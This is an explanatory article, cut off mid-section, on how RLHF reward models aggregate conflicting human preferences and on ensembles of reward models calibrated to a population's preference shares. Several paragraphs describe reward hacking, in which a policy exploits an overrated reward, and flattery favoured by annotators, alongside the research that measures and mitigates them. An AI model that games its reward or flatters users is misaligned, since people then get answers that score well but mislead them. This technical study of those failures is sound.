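# Representing diverse human preferences with ensembles of reward models

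## How do language models learn from human preferences, and what happens when people disagree?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for fitting a language model's behaviour to what people want from it. A language model could produce many different responses to almost any prompt, which may be a single question or a whole conversation so far. People find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write down in advance what makes a response good. RLHF condenses many of these choices into a single learned score, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

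Training a language model with a single score for each response works well where people broadly agree. Where they disagree, the mathematics of training determines how that score resolves the disagreement. Some researchers therefore propose replacing the single score with an ensemble, a set of weighted scoring functions whose combined preferences reflect how opinion is divided in the population.

### The two steps of RLHF

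Language models learn human preferences from pairwise comparisons, in which one person chooses the better of two responses to the same prompt. A reward function $r$ gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$ for how desirable it is, and a reward model is a reward function learned from human feedback. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), engineers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. These reward models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

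To learn from choices, the reward model needs an assumption about how scores produce them. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability: a gap of 0 between the two rewards gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only gaps matter, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing. Training then searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the logistic loss

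$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))\big)\Big)$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons, $y^+$ is the response the annotator chose and $y^-$ the one the annotator passed over. A comparison adds almost nothing to the loss when the chosen response scores far above the other, and a lot when the order is wrong.

The formula assumes one $r$ for everybody, so when two annotators choose differently, the model treats the difference as random error around a shared truth. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that annotators are interchangeable under this view.

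The second step trains the policy, which is the language model's behaviour described as the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ of each response to a prompt. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

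Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $D$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the new probabilities differ from the old ones and equals zero when they are the same. $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high reward. (Many other papers use $\beta$ for the weight on the KL penalty, so a large value keeps the new policy closer to the starting model.) If training reached the exact optimum, the new policy would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\exp(\beta r(x,y))$. A large $\beta$ therefore turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability.

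### The voting rule inside the loss

When people disagree, the preference share $P(y \succ y')$ is the fraction who prefer response $y$ to response $y'$. With unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give every response its own reward, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. The name comes from the voting rule of the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda.

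The proof is short. Fix a prompt, and let $z$ be a rival drawn at random from the candidate responses. At the minimum of the average loss, the derivative with respect to each $r(y)$ is zero, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

for every response $y$. The right side is the Borda score of $y$. The left side has the form $f(r(y))$ with $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(t - r(z))]$, and $f$ is the same function for every response. Since $\sigma$ always rises, so does $f$. A response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

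The equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF, adding a small penalty on large rewards to handle data for which the loss otherwise has no minimum.

The rule can be illustrated with a population in which 60% of people rank three responses in the order a, b, c, and the other 40% rank them b, c, a.

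| Response | Share preferring it to a | Share preferring it to b | Share preferring it to c | Sum of shares | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 |
| b | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| c | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | 0 |

Halving the sums gives the Borda scores, since each response has two rivals. Response b has the highest score, although 60% of people put response a first. Solving the equation above for this population gives rewards of about 1.55 for b, 1.24 for a and 0 for c. With these rewards, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 42% of people prefer a to b, but 60% actually do. If the starting model gives the three responses equal probability, a policy trained with $\beta = 1$ produces response b about 51% of the time and response a about 38% of the time. With $\beta = 10$, it produces b about 95% of the time.

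Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) ran this same population through real training in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, where they argue for a different voting rule, maximal lotteries. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for its favourite colour, and drew 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population in which 60% ranked blue, red, green and 40% ranked red, green, blue. After RLHF the model answered "red" with probability close to one. When they left green out of the data and trained again, it answered "blue", although no simulated person had changed their mind about red and blue. This is the outcome the theorem predicts, but the set-up is a toy, with one prompt and one-word answers, and a strong drift penalty would have kept the model nearer to its starting probabilities.

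The dependence on a third option matters more for language models than for elections, because the candidates are samples from a model and many are close paraphrases of each other. Adding a second response almost identical to c raises b's Borda score from 0.7 to 0.8, while a's stays at 0.6. The rule also rewards insincere voting. If the 60% falsely reported the order a, c, b, the sums would become 1.2 for a, 1.0 for c and 0.8 for b, and a, their favourite, would win.

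Some people defend Borda because it favours responses that compare well with many alternatives over responses that a narrow majority prefers. In the example, b is a reasonable compromise because nobody ranks it last. Critics usually object that Borda favours bland answers that many people find merely acceptable over distinctive ones.

Many developers change the rule before training begins, probably without thinking of it that way. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments reduce the votes on each pair to one majority label and discard the split as noise. In the example, the labels then rank a over b, a over c and b over c, so a wins. This is the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. It respects the 60% but ignores the 40% entirely, since a 60/40 split and a 99/1 split produce the same label.

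Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that ordinary RLHF conflicts less with majorities than the Borda result suggests. They show that, under mild assumptions, it selects the response that beats every other in a majority vote, when there is one. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe the assumption as one evaluator per comparison. With one label per pair, the training loss has no split vote to average, only a winner and a loser, much as after flattening. But that label comes from one person, and in the example it would favour b over a four times in ten. A reward model that generalises across thousands of similar prompts, each with a single label, would end up averaging those labels, so the vote shares would affect its rewards again.

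The theorem also assumes that the reward model is completely flexible, which no real one is. A real model's responses share parameters, so raising the score of one response changes the scores of others. When rewards are linear in a fixed set of features, the fitted reward can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second. According to Halpern and colleagues, every standard voting rule avoids this failure.

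The choice of loss, the handling of labels and the selection of candidate responses together amount to a voting rule. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this is true even when designers mean to stay neutral about whose preferences count. No setting is neutral, because averaging the votes can produce a different winner from flattening them.

### An early attempt to detect disagreement

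Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, users of an imaginary college-admissions chatbot say whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If most users come from richer families, most comparisons favour leaving this information out. The reward model has no input for income, so it cannot tell richer users from poorer ones, and training makes the chatbot provide the information less often to everyone, including the students who depend on it.

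Their remedy, distributional preference learning, replaces the single number for each response with a distribution of numbers. In one version the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and predicts that the share of people preferring $y$ to $y'$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread is meant to capture disagreement and need not shrink as data accumulate.

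They tested the idea on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Mixing the halves hides which instruction an annotator was following. They measured $r^2$, the fraction of the variation in scores that the response itself accounts for. It was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness half and 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness half, but only 0.53 for one trained on the mixture. In a second version of the method, which used a different form of distribution, $r^2$ was 0.63 for helpfulness, 0.53 for harmlessness and 0.41 for the mixture.

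The spread of scores also helped identify harmful answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving them, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Judging each response by a pessimistic score, one it would exceed 99% of the time according to its distribution, reduced this to 13% in the better of the two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

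These results come from 2023 models and are now mainly of historical interest. The hidden difference was also artificial, between two sets of instructions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about people with opposed values. A deeper limit is that the method gives each response its own distribution and treats the distributions as independent. It can therefore flag a response as divisive, but it doesn't record whether the people who like that response also like another divisive one.

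### What a single reward cannot fit

Dong and colleagues examined whether a richer internal representation would solve the problem. A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, called its representation, and computes the reward from that list, so two responses with the same representation must receive the same reward. The researchers proved that the excess loss, the gap between a reward model's loss and that of a perfect predictor of the shares, splits exactly into two parts. The first, the embedding loss, comes from merging responses that people distinguish. The second, the agreement cost, comes from shares that no single reward could produce, however finely it distinguished the responses.

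In their example, preferences among three responses form a cycle: two thirds of the population prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. A coarse representation that merges the first and third must predict 50% for that pair instead of two thirds. A fine representation separates all three but still cannot match these shares, because each gap in reward would have to be $\log 2$, while the gaps around any loop of responses must add up to zero.

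The split between embedding loss and agreement cost implies a tradeoff. As the representation becomes richer, the lower bound on the embedding loss falls, but the lower bound on the agreement cost rises because finer distinctions expose more cycles. In tests on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot dialogues, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as predicted, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate representation size.

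That last finding needs some care, because a richer representation that keeps every distinction of a coarser one can always reproduce the coarser one's rewards, so the lowest attainable total error cannot go up. In the three-response example, it stays the same. The best reward is constant under both representations, and the same error is counted as agreement cost instead of embedding loss. Where the representations are nested in this way, as in the synthetic data, an intermediate optimum has to come from how the rewards were fitted or measured. The result does show that refining the representation converts embedding loss into agreement cost, which remains as long as there is only one reward.

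A Bradley-Terry reward can fail to represent a population's preferences even when the majorities contain no cycle. In the 60/40 example, majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and a to c. To match the 60% who prefer a to b and the 60% who prefer a to c, the reward for a must exceed the rewards for b and c by the same amount, $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. Then b and c have equal rewards, so the model predicts an even split between them, although everyone prefers b.

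Treating the reward as only a ranking does not help. Each of the six possible rankings of three responses puts either a above b or b above a, so whichever one the designers pick turns a 60/40 split between a and b into 100/0. Two weighted rankings are enough, though. If the order a, b, c has weight 0.6 and the order b, c, a has weight 0.4, the total weight behind each preference equals the share of people who hold it, on all three pairs. This property is called pairwise calibration.

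## When does a set of reward models represent people in proportion?

Researchers train ensembles of reward models either to reduce error or to represent people who disagree. Training to reduce error assumes that there is a single correct reward and that several imperfect estimates of it are safer than one. In an ensemble meant to represent disagreement, each member stands for a different way of ranking responses. The two kinds of ensemble can look alike, since each is a list of reward models, but they need different training and different tests of success.

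### Ensembles that reduce error

Training a policy against a reward model favours the responses that the model overrates. Beyond some point, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that one overrates will usually get a lower score from the others, so their combined score is harder to exploit.

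Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this idea with a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained five small reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They drew up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the best combined score, which was either the mean of the five scores, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for variance. Compared with a single small reward model, the ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30%. When they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, the improvement rose to about 75%. They added these errors to imitate human annotators, who typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time, so the experiment treats disagreement between people as random error.

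In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and found smaller gains. They had a policy write many summaries of the same text and kept the highest-scoring one. When a single reward model scored the summaries, the chosen one beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and to 90% with an ensemble whose members also had separate pretraining (the initial training on general text). The ensembles did not remove errors that their members shared. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the human data.

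Both experiments used small models that are now several generations old, but recent theory explains the pattern. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy converges to the one that its mean reward would produce. Independent errors cancel, and any bias in the mean remains. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the variance of the average error $\bar e$:

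$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{J}$$

Here $J$ is the number of evaluators, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each evaluator's error and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. When $\rho$ is positive, the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, however many evaluators the designers add. In one of the designers' tests, four evaluators were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In another, which involved choosing among candidate answers to school mathematics problems, using the mean of five evaluators instead of a single one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain mean.

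They also proved that nobody can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If a response's true quality were higher by some amount and every evaluator's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be the same.

Reducing error in this way does not improve the representation of minorities. Suppose, as before, that 60% of people rank three responses in the order a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a, and that engineers train five reward models on everyone's pooled comparisons. If they use majority labels, all five models learn the order a, b, c. If they use the raw votes and have enough data, all five learn the Borda order b, a, c. In both cases, all five rank a and b the same way even though people divide 60/40 on them, and adding more models would not change this. Models trained with different random seeds may disagree on a near tie, but that disagreement comes from randomness in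 training and tends to disappear with more data. Penalising variance makes representation worse, because it lowers the score of any response on which the models differ.

### The definition of pairwise calibration

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, treat the split itself as the thing to learn. Their ensemble consists of reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with non-negative weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that sum to one. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$, the ensemble's share for $y$ is

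$$\hat p(x,y,y') = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y) > r_j(x,y')\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so $\hat p$ is the total weight of the members that score $y$ above $y'$. If $p(x,y,y')$ is the population's preference share, the calibration error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y,y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(\hat p(x,y,y') - p(x,y,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

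An ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if this error is at most $\varepsilon$, and perfectly calibrated if it is zero. The definition needs no information about who the annotators are or which groups they belong to.

In the 60/40 population, an ensemble of the two rankings described earlier, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, matches all three shares.

| | Population | Two weighted members | Best single ranking (a, b, c) | Borda ranking (b, a, c) |
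|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share for a over b | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Share for a over c | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Share for b over c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared error | – | 0 | 0.107 | 0.173 |

The best single ranking is off by 0.4 on two shares, so its mean squared error is $(0.16 + 0.16 + 0)/3 \approx 0.107$. A single Bradley-Terry reward has a lower error, about 0.031, if we read its predicted probabilities as shares, but a policy trained on that reward still favours b for everybody.

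Because the error is an average, it can be small even when the gap is large on some pairs. An error of 0.01 could mean a gap of 10 percentage points on every pair, or a gap of 50 points on 4% of pairs and none elsewhere. The pairs come from the starting model, so responses that it rarely produces have little effect on the error. If a minority prefers a style of answer that the starting model almost never writes, an ensemble can fail to represent that preference and still have a low calibration error.

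The members of a calibrated ensemble need not correspond to real groups of people. Many different populations produce the same shares, so Halpern and colleagues aim for any ensemble that matches those shares. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example of a model that is right about a population but wrong about the groups within it. Two groups are the same size, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that swaps the two percentages gets both groups badly wrong, but its overall figure of 50% is exactly right. Calibration over a whole population therefore does not justify presenting one member as representing a particular group.

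### When calibrated rewards give uncalibrated policies

The definition counts only which response a member scores higher, so a gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 10. This prevents a member that scores on a large scale from outweighing the others, as it could if engineers averaged the rewards. The rule also suits the data, since a pairwise comparison records which response someone preferred but not how strongly. Halpern and colleagues chose it mainly because it keeps the mathematics manageable, and because the order of the rewards largely determines how the trained policies behave.

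In an appendix they show where the link between rewards and policies breaks. Suppose engineers train a separate policy on each member's reward, with the RLHF objective described earlier and its parameter $\beta$ for how strongly training favours high reward. When the fully trained policy for member $j$ produces one of the responses $y$ and $y'$, the probability that it produces $y$ is

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\big(r_j(x,y) - r_j(x,y')\big) + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

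Policy-level calibration replaces the 0 or 1 in the definition of $\hat p$ with this probability. As $\beta$ grows, the first term dominates, so the probability approaches 0 or 1 and the two versions agree. When $\beta$ is small, they can differ a lot.

For example, suppose both members of the 60/40 ensemble give a reward of 2 to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third, and the starting model produces all three responses equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the policy-level share for a over b is 49% instead of 60%, so the majority now favors b even though the rewards are perfectly calibrated. The share for b over c is 73%, although everyone prefers b to c. With $\beta = 10$, every share is correct to within a hundredth of a percentage point. If the starting model instead produces b ten times as often as a, the share for a over b at $\beta = 1$ drops to 13%.

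Raising $\beta$ solves this problem but increases reward hacking, because it weakens the penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point. In their reinforcement-learning tests, Coste and colleagues had to combine their ensembles with a small penalty of this kind to prevent overoptimisation completely. An ensemble built to represent people is more vulnerable to reward hacking than theirs, because each policy learns from only one member and gets no protection from the others. Engineers could replace each member with the average of several copies, but this would multiply the compute required.

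Even policy-level calibration does not describe what users see. Suppose the system picks a member at random according to the weights and uses its policy, with $\beta = 10$. It then produces a about 60% of the time, b about 40% and c almost never, although 40% of people prefer c to a. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally in their survey that a reward model with a desirable property need not lead to a policy with the same property.

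Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, avoid the gap by defining proportionality on the outputs. If $w_y$ is the fraction of people who rank response $y$ first, they require $\pi(y)/w_y$ to be at least some level $\lambda$ for every response, with $\lambda = 1$ meaning exact proportion. This standard uses only people's first choices. The 60/40 ensemble almost exactly meets it when the system samples members by weight, but only by luck, because a calibrated ensemble may have no member that ranks a group's favourite first.

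### The case for proportion

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims that people often conflate when discussing pluralism: covering the range of views people hold, following a perspective that someone specifies, and reproducing how common each view is. Pairwise calibration applies the third aim to choices between two responses. It needs its own justification, since a system could cover every view without weighting each by how common it is.

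One argument for proportional weights comes from near ties. Kim and colleagues consider two responses, one preferred by barely more than half the population. RLHF without a drift penalty always produces the slightly more popular response, and so does Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy no other policy can beat in a majority vote. A tiny change in opinion, or a few mistaken labels, can therefore change which response everyone receives. With proportional weights, a shift of one percentage point in opinion shifts the weights by one percentage point.

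Proportional representation also limits how much a group can gain by voting insincerely, as the 60% could under the Borda rule. In a perfectly calibrated ensemble, the members that rank a first have a total weight of at most 0.6, whatever the 60% report, because the other 40% still prefer b to a.

Another argument for an ensemble is that it preserves variety. Both papers by Halpern and colleagues discuss preference collapse, in which training towards a single reward amplifies majority views and makes responses less diverse. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites evidence that human preferences already vary substantially more than the responses of language models. A separate reward for every user would also preserve variety, but it might reinforce people's existing biases and leave them in echo chambers. Halpern and colleagues favour a small ensemble partly for this reason.

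In the 60/40 population, sampling members by weight gives people their favourite response 52% of the time, while majority rule, which always produces a, would do so 60% of the time. Sampling also gives people their last choice 24% of the time, which the compromise of always producing b would never do. Since proportion does worse than one of these alternatives on each measure for a single response, the case for it has to rest on fairness over many responses, or on the value of recording the split so that designers can decide openly what to do with it. The second argument seems stronger to the extent that designers can use a calibrated ensemble without sampling from it, for instance by showing several answers side by side.

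### Objections to mirroring a population

Some disagreement is error. Suppose everyone ranks three responses in the order a, b, c, but a quarter of the recorded choices are wrong at random. For each pair, the higher-ranked response then gets 75% of the recorded choices. One perfectly calibrated ensemble has a member with weight 0.75 that ranks the responses correctly and another with weight 0.25 that ranks them backwards. Nobody holds the backwards view, but the shares would be the same if a quarter of people did and all choices were recorded correctly.

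Systematic misconceptions are harder to handle than random slips. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that typical respondents in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated and overestimate extreme poverty. An ensemble calibrated to their judgments could give most of its weight to false answers. People also say they want honest and accurate AI, yet tend to reward answers that agree with them. If nearly all annotators prefer flattery, nearly all the weight will go to reward models that favor it, and the problem will not show up in the calibration error.

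Supporters of proportion can reply that they never meant it for questions of fact. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) reserves pluralism for disagreements that facts cannot resolve. For other questions, designers can check answers against reality. This works well for vaccination rates, but less well when people disagree partly about which facts matter, as they often do over policy. Someone also still has to decide which prompts facts can settle and which they can't.

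On highly contested topics, Halpern and colleagues do not want a model to express its own opinion or to mirror the population, and they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They add that frequent refusals make a system less useful and that apparently neutral answers can contain hidden framing biases. People can disagree about which of two summaries of a dispute is fairer, so neutrality moves some of the disagreement to the choice of framing. If a system instead samples one view per answer, a user who asks once does not learn that others disagree. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* argues that genuine conflicts of value should be visible within a discussion and that no property of the overall distribution of outputs guarantees this.

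The most serious objection is that a set of reward models that represents people accurately also reproduces their prejudices and harmful customs. Kazeev and Phan give the example of a place where people regard bribery as normal. Aligning a model with local preferences there would push it towards helping with bribes. They propose that developers train for competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow pluralism only within those limits.

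A single reward also has this problem. With majority labels, a prejudice that 60% of people share becomes the rule for everyone, whereas a calibrated ensemble gives it a weight of 0.6. Majority labels would suppress a prejudice that only 20% share, but a calibrated ensemble would preserve it. Halpern and colleagues can remove ensemble members that disagree unusually often with the population, with some loss of calibration. But this filters out unpopular rankings whether or not they are harmful, and it would leave a widespread prejudice in place.

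Some fixed limits therefore look necessary, and Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that leading supporters of pluralism already accept this. The disagreement is mainly about whether the limits or the representation should come first. Calibration cannot determine where to set the limits, because it takes the annotators' preferences as given.

It also takes the choice of annotators as given. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that RLHF aligns a model with the people who supply the labels, who may over-represent some demographic groups. If a third of the population supplies half the annotators, a perfectly calibrated ensemble gives that group half the vote, and the error measured on those annotators is still zero.

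## How many reward models are needed, and how are they trained?

An ensemble with a separate reward function for each person's preferences, all weighted equally, is perfectly calibrated if each person's choices are consistent enough for some reward function to reproduce them. This is impractical because it needs as many models as there are people, and nobody knows anyone's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues proved that a much smaller ensemble can come close to perfect calibration, and they trained ensembles of eight reward models to test how well this works on real votes.

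### A random sample of people is enough

Suppose someone could draw $k$ people at random and turn each one's preferences into a member with weight $1/k$. For a pair of responses where a share $p$ of the population prefers the first, let $T$ be the number of sampled people who prefer it. $T$ follows a binomial distribution, and the ensemble's share is $T/k$. On average this equals $p$, and its expected squared error is

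$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\tfrac{T}{k} - p\big)^2\Big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}$$

because $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p = 1/2$. The bound holds for every pair, so it also holds for the average over pairs, which is the calibration error. Since random samples have an expected calibration error of at most $1/(4k)$, at least one sample must do that well. An ensemble of $1/(4\varepsilon)$ members, rounded up, can therefore achieve a calibration error of $\varepsilon$.

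This formula does not depend on the size of the population or the number of prompts or responses. Similarly, an opinion poll of a thousand people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a typical error of ten percentage points, 25 members are enough. Halving the typical error takes four times as many members, so an error of five points takes 100 members and an error of one point takes 2,500. With eight members, the theorem guarantees only a typical error of about 18 points.

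These numbers are upper limits. If 84% of people agreed on every pair, $p(1-p)$ would be 0.134 instead of 0.25, and 14 members would be enough for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Choosing members deliberately can also give a much lower error than sampling them at random. In the population where 60% rank three responses a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a, two people drawn at random give an expected calibration error of 0.08, while one ranking of each kind, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, gives zero error.

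Almanza, Chierichetti and colleagues had already used the sampling argument for weighted sets of rankings in *RUMs from Head-to-Head Contests* (2022). A RUM, or random utility model, is equivalent to a probability distribution over rankings. They found that ten rankings were enough to approximate all the datasets they tried, so the number needed in practice may be well below the bound.

### Removing extreme members

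A calibrated ensemble can contain a member whose preferences almost nobody shares. To identify such members, Halpern and colleagues define a disagreement score $\Phi(r)$, the probability that a reward function $r$ and a randomly drawn person prefer different responses in a random pair. Let $\Phi_{\min}$ be the lowest score that any reward function can achieve. They prove that if an ensemble has calibration error $\varepsilon$, then for any $\beta \ge 2$ the members with

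$$\Phi(r) > \beta\,\Phi_{\min} + (\beta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

have a total weight of at most $1/(\beta-1)$. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in the RLHF objective.) Designers can delete all of these members, and the calibration error of the remaining ensemble is at most $\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \tfrac{1}{\beta-1}\big)^2$. They don't need any new votes to do so, because the procedure compares each member only with the ensemble's own shares.

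The proof uses the fact that a ranking's distance from the ensemble's shares equals its average distance from a randomly drawn member. So if some ranking is close to those shares, most of the weight must be on members close to that ranking. The terms in $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ account for the difference between the ensemble's shares and the real ones.

The guarantee is weak. For a population that agrees on almost everything, with $\Phi_{\min} = 0.05$, and an ensemble with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, setting $\beta = 11$ gives a threshold of $0.55 + 0.12 = 0.67$. A member could disagree with people on two thirds of all pairs, which is worse than flipping a coin, and still count as acceptable. Pruning could also raise the typical calibration error from 1 percentage point to 11. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ instead, the threshold would be 1.75, which excludes no member because $\Phi$ is a probability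 and can't exceed 1.

The theorem is even less useful for populations with real disagreement. In one of the datasets described below, the majority on each pair contains 63% of the annotators on average, so even a reward function that always sided with the majority would disagree with people about 37% of the time. With $\Phi_{\min} = 0.37$ and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is 4.19. Even with perfect calibration, the threshold drops below 1 only when $\beta$ is below 2.7. The theorem then allows pruning to remove 59% of the weight and raise the calibration error to 0.35, whereas predicting an even split on every pair would never give an error above 0.25. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for the populations that most need an ensemble, although designers can still delete the highest-scoring members and measure the effect.

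Deleting them can leave a minority unrepresented, which the bound doesn't reflect. Suppose 90% of people rank all responses one way and 10% rank them exactly the opposite way. The member that represents the 10% has a disagreement score of 0.9, while the other has a score of 0.1. With $\beta = 8$ the threshold is 0.8, so pruning removes the minority's only member. The calibration error rises only from 0 to 0.01, even though 10% of people are no longer represented. The score can also miss dangerous members, because it averages over all pairs. A member that encodes ordinary preferences on 99% of prompts and cruel ones on the rest would score about as well as one that encodes ordinary preferences on every prompt.

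### The difficulty of exact calibration

The sampling argument shows that a good ensemble exists, but not how to find it. Halpern and colleagues studied the search in a simplified case with one prompt, $m$ possible responses and exact knowledge of every preference share. Each ranking of the responses can be written as a list of zeros and ones, one for each of the $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. The population's shares are a weighted average of these lists, so they form a point in the linear ordering polytope, the shape whose corners are the lists.

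Any point in a shape like this with $d$ dimensions is a weighted average of at most $d + 1$ corners, by Carathéodory's theorem. A perfectly calibrated ensemble therefore needs at most $m(m-1)/2 + 1$ members. For ten responses, that is at most 46 members, even though there are more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

Finding those members is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every large input unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof starts from the fact that some lists of shares are impossible. A single ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", so in any population these three shares add up to at most 2. Three equally weighted rankings can give each statement a share of two thirds, but no population can give each a share of 0.7.

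A fast algorithm for finding ensembles would therefore also be a fast test of whether a list of shares is possible, since one could run it and check whether its output matched the list. A theorem about convex shapes turns any such test into a fast way to minimise linear functions over the polytope. Minimising one of these functions solves minimum feedback arc set, a classic problem in which items are connected by arrows and the task is to order them so that as few arrows as possible point backwards. The number of backward arrows is a linear function of a ranking's zeros and ones, and its minimum over the polytope occurs at a corner, which is an actual ranking. Minimum feedback arc set is NP-hard, so finding the ensemble must be NP-hard too.

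This result matters less in practice than it might seem, because it concerns exact calibration in the worst case. Almanza and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that comes as close as desired to the smallest possible average error. It finds useful rankings by approximately solving the same arrow problem. A faster version, which has no guarantee on running time, reproduced the shares in election data perfectly and had an average error of at most about 0.001 on every dataset they tried. Minimising the largest error on any pair, instead of the average, remains NP-hard. *Approximating a RUM from Distributions on k-Slates* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2023) extended the algorithm from pairs to choices among any fixed number of options.

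These algorithms rank a fixed list, but a language model can write an essentially unlimited number of responses. Its designers therefore need reward functions that can score text nobody has compared. Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey that learned preferences must carry over to new responses, new prompts and people who never gave feedback.

### Learning from a few votes per pair

A real dataset contains $N$ pairs of responses, each with votes from perhaps four people. The share of votes for a response, often called a soft label, is only an estimate of the population's preference share. With $n$ voters, sampling noise adds a constant to the error that researchers measure:

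$$\text{expected measured error} = \text{calibration error} + C, \qquad C = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{n}$$

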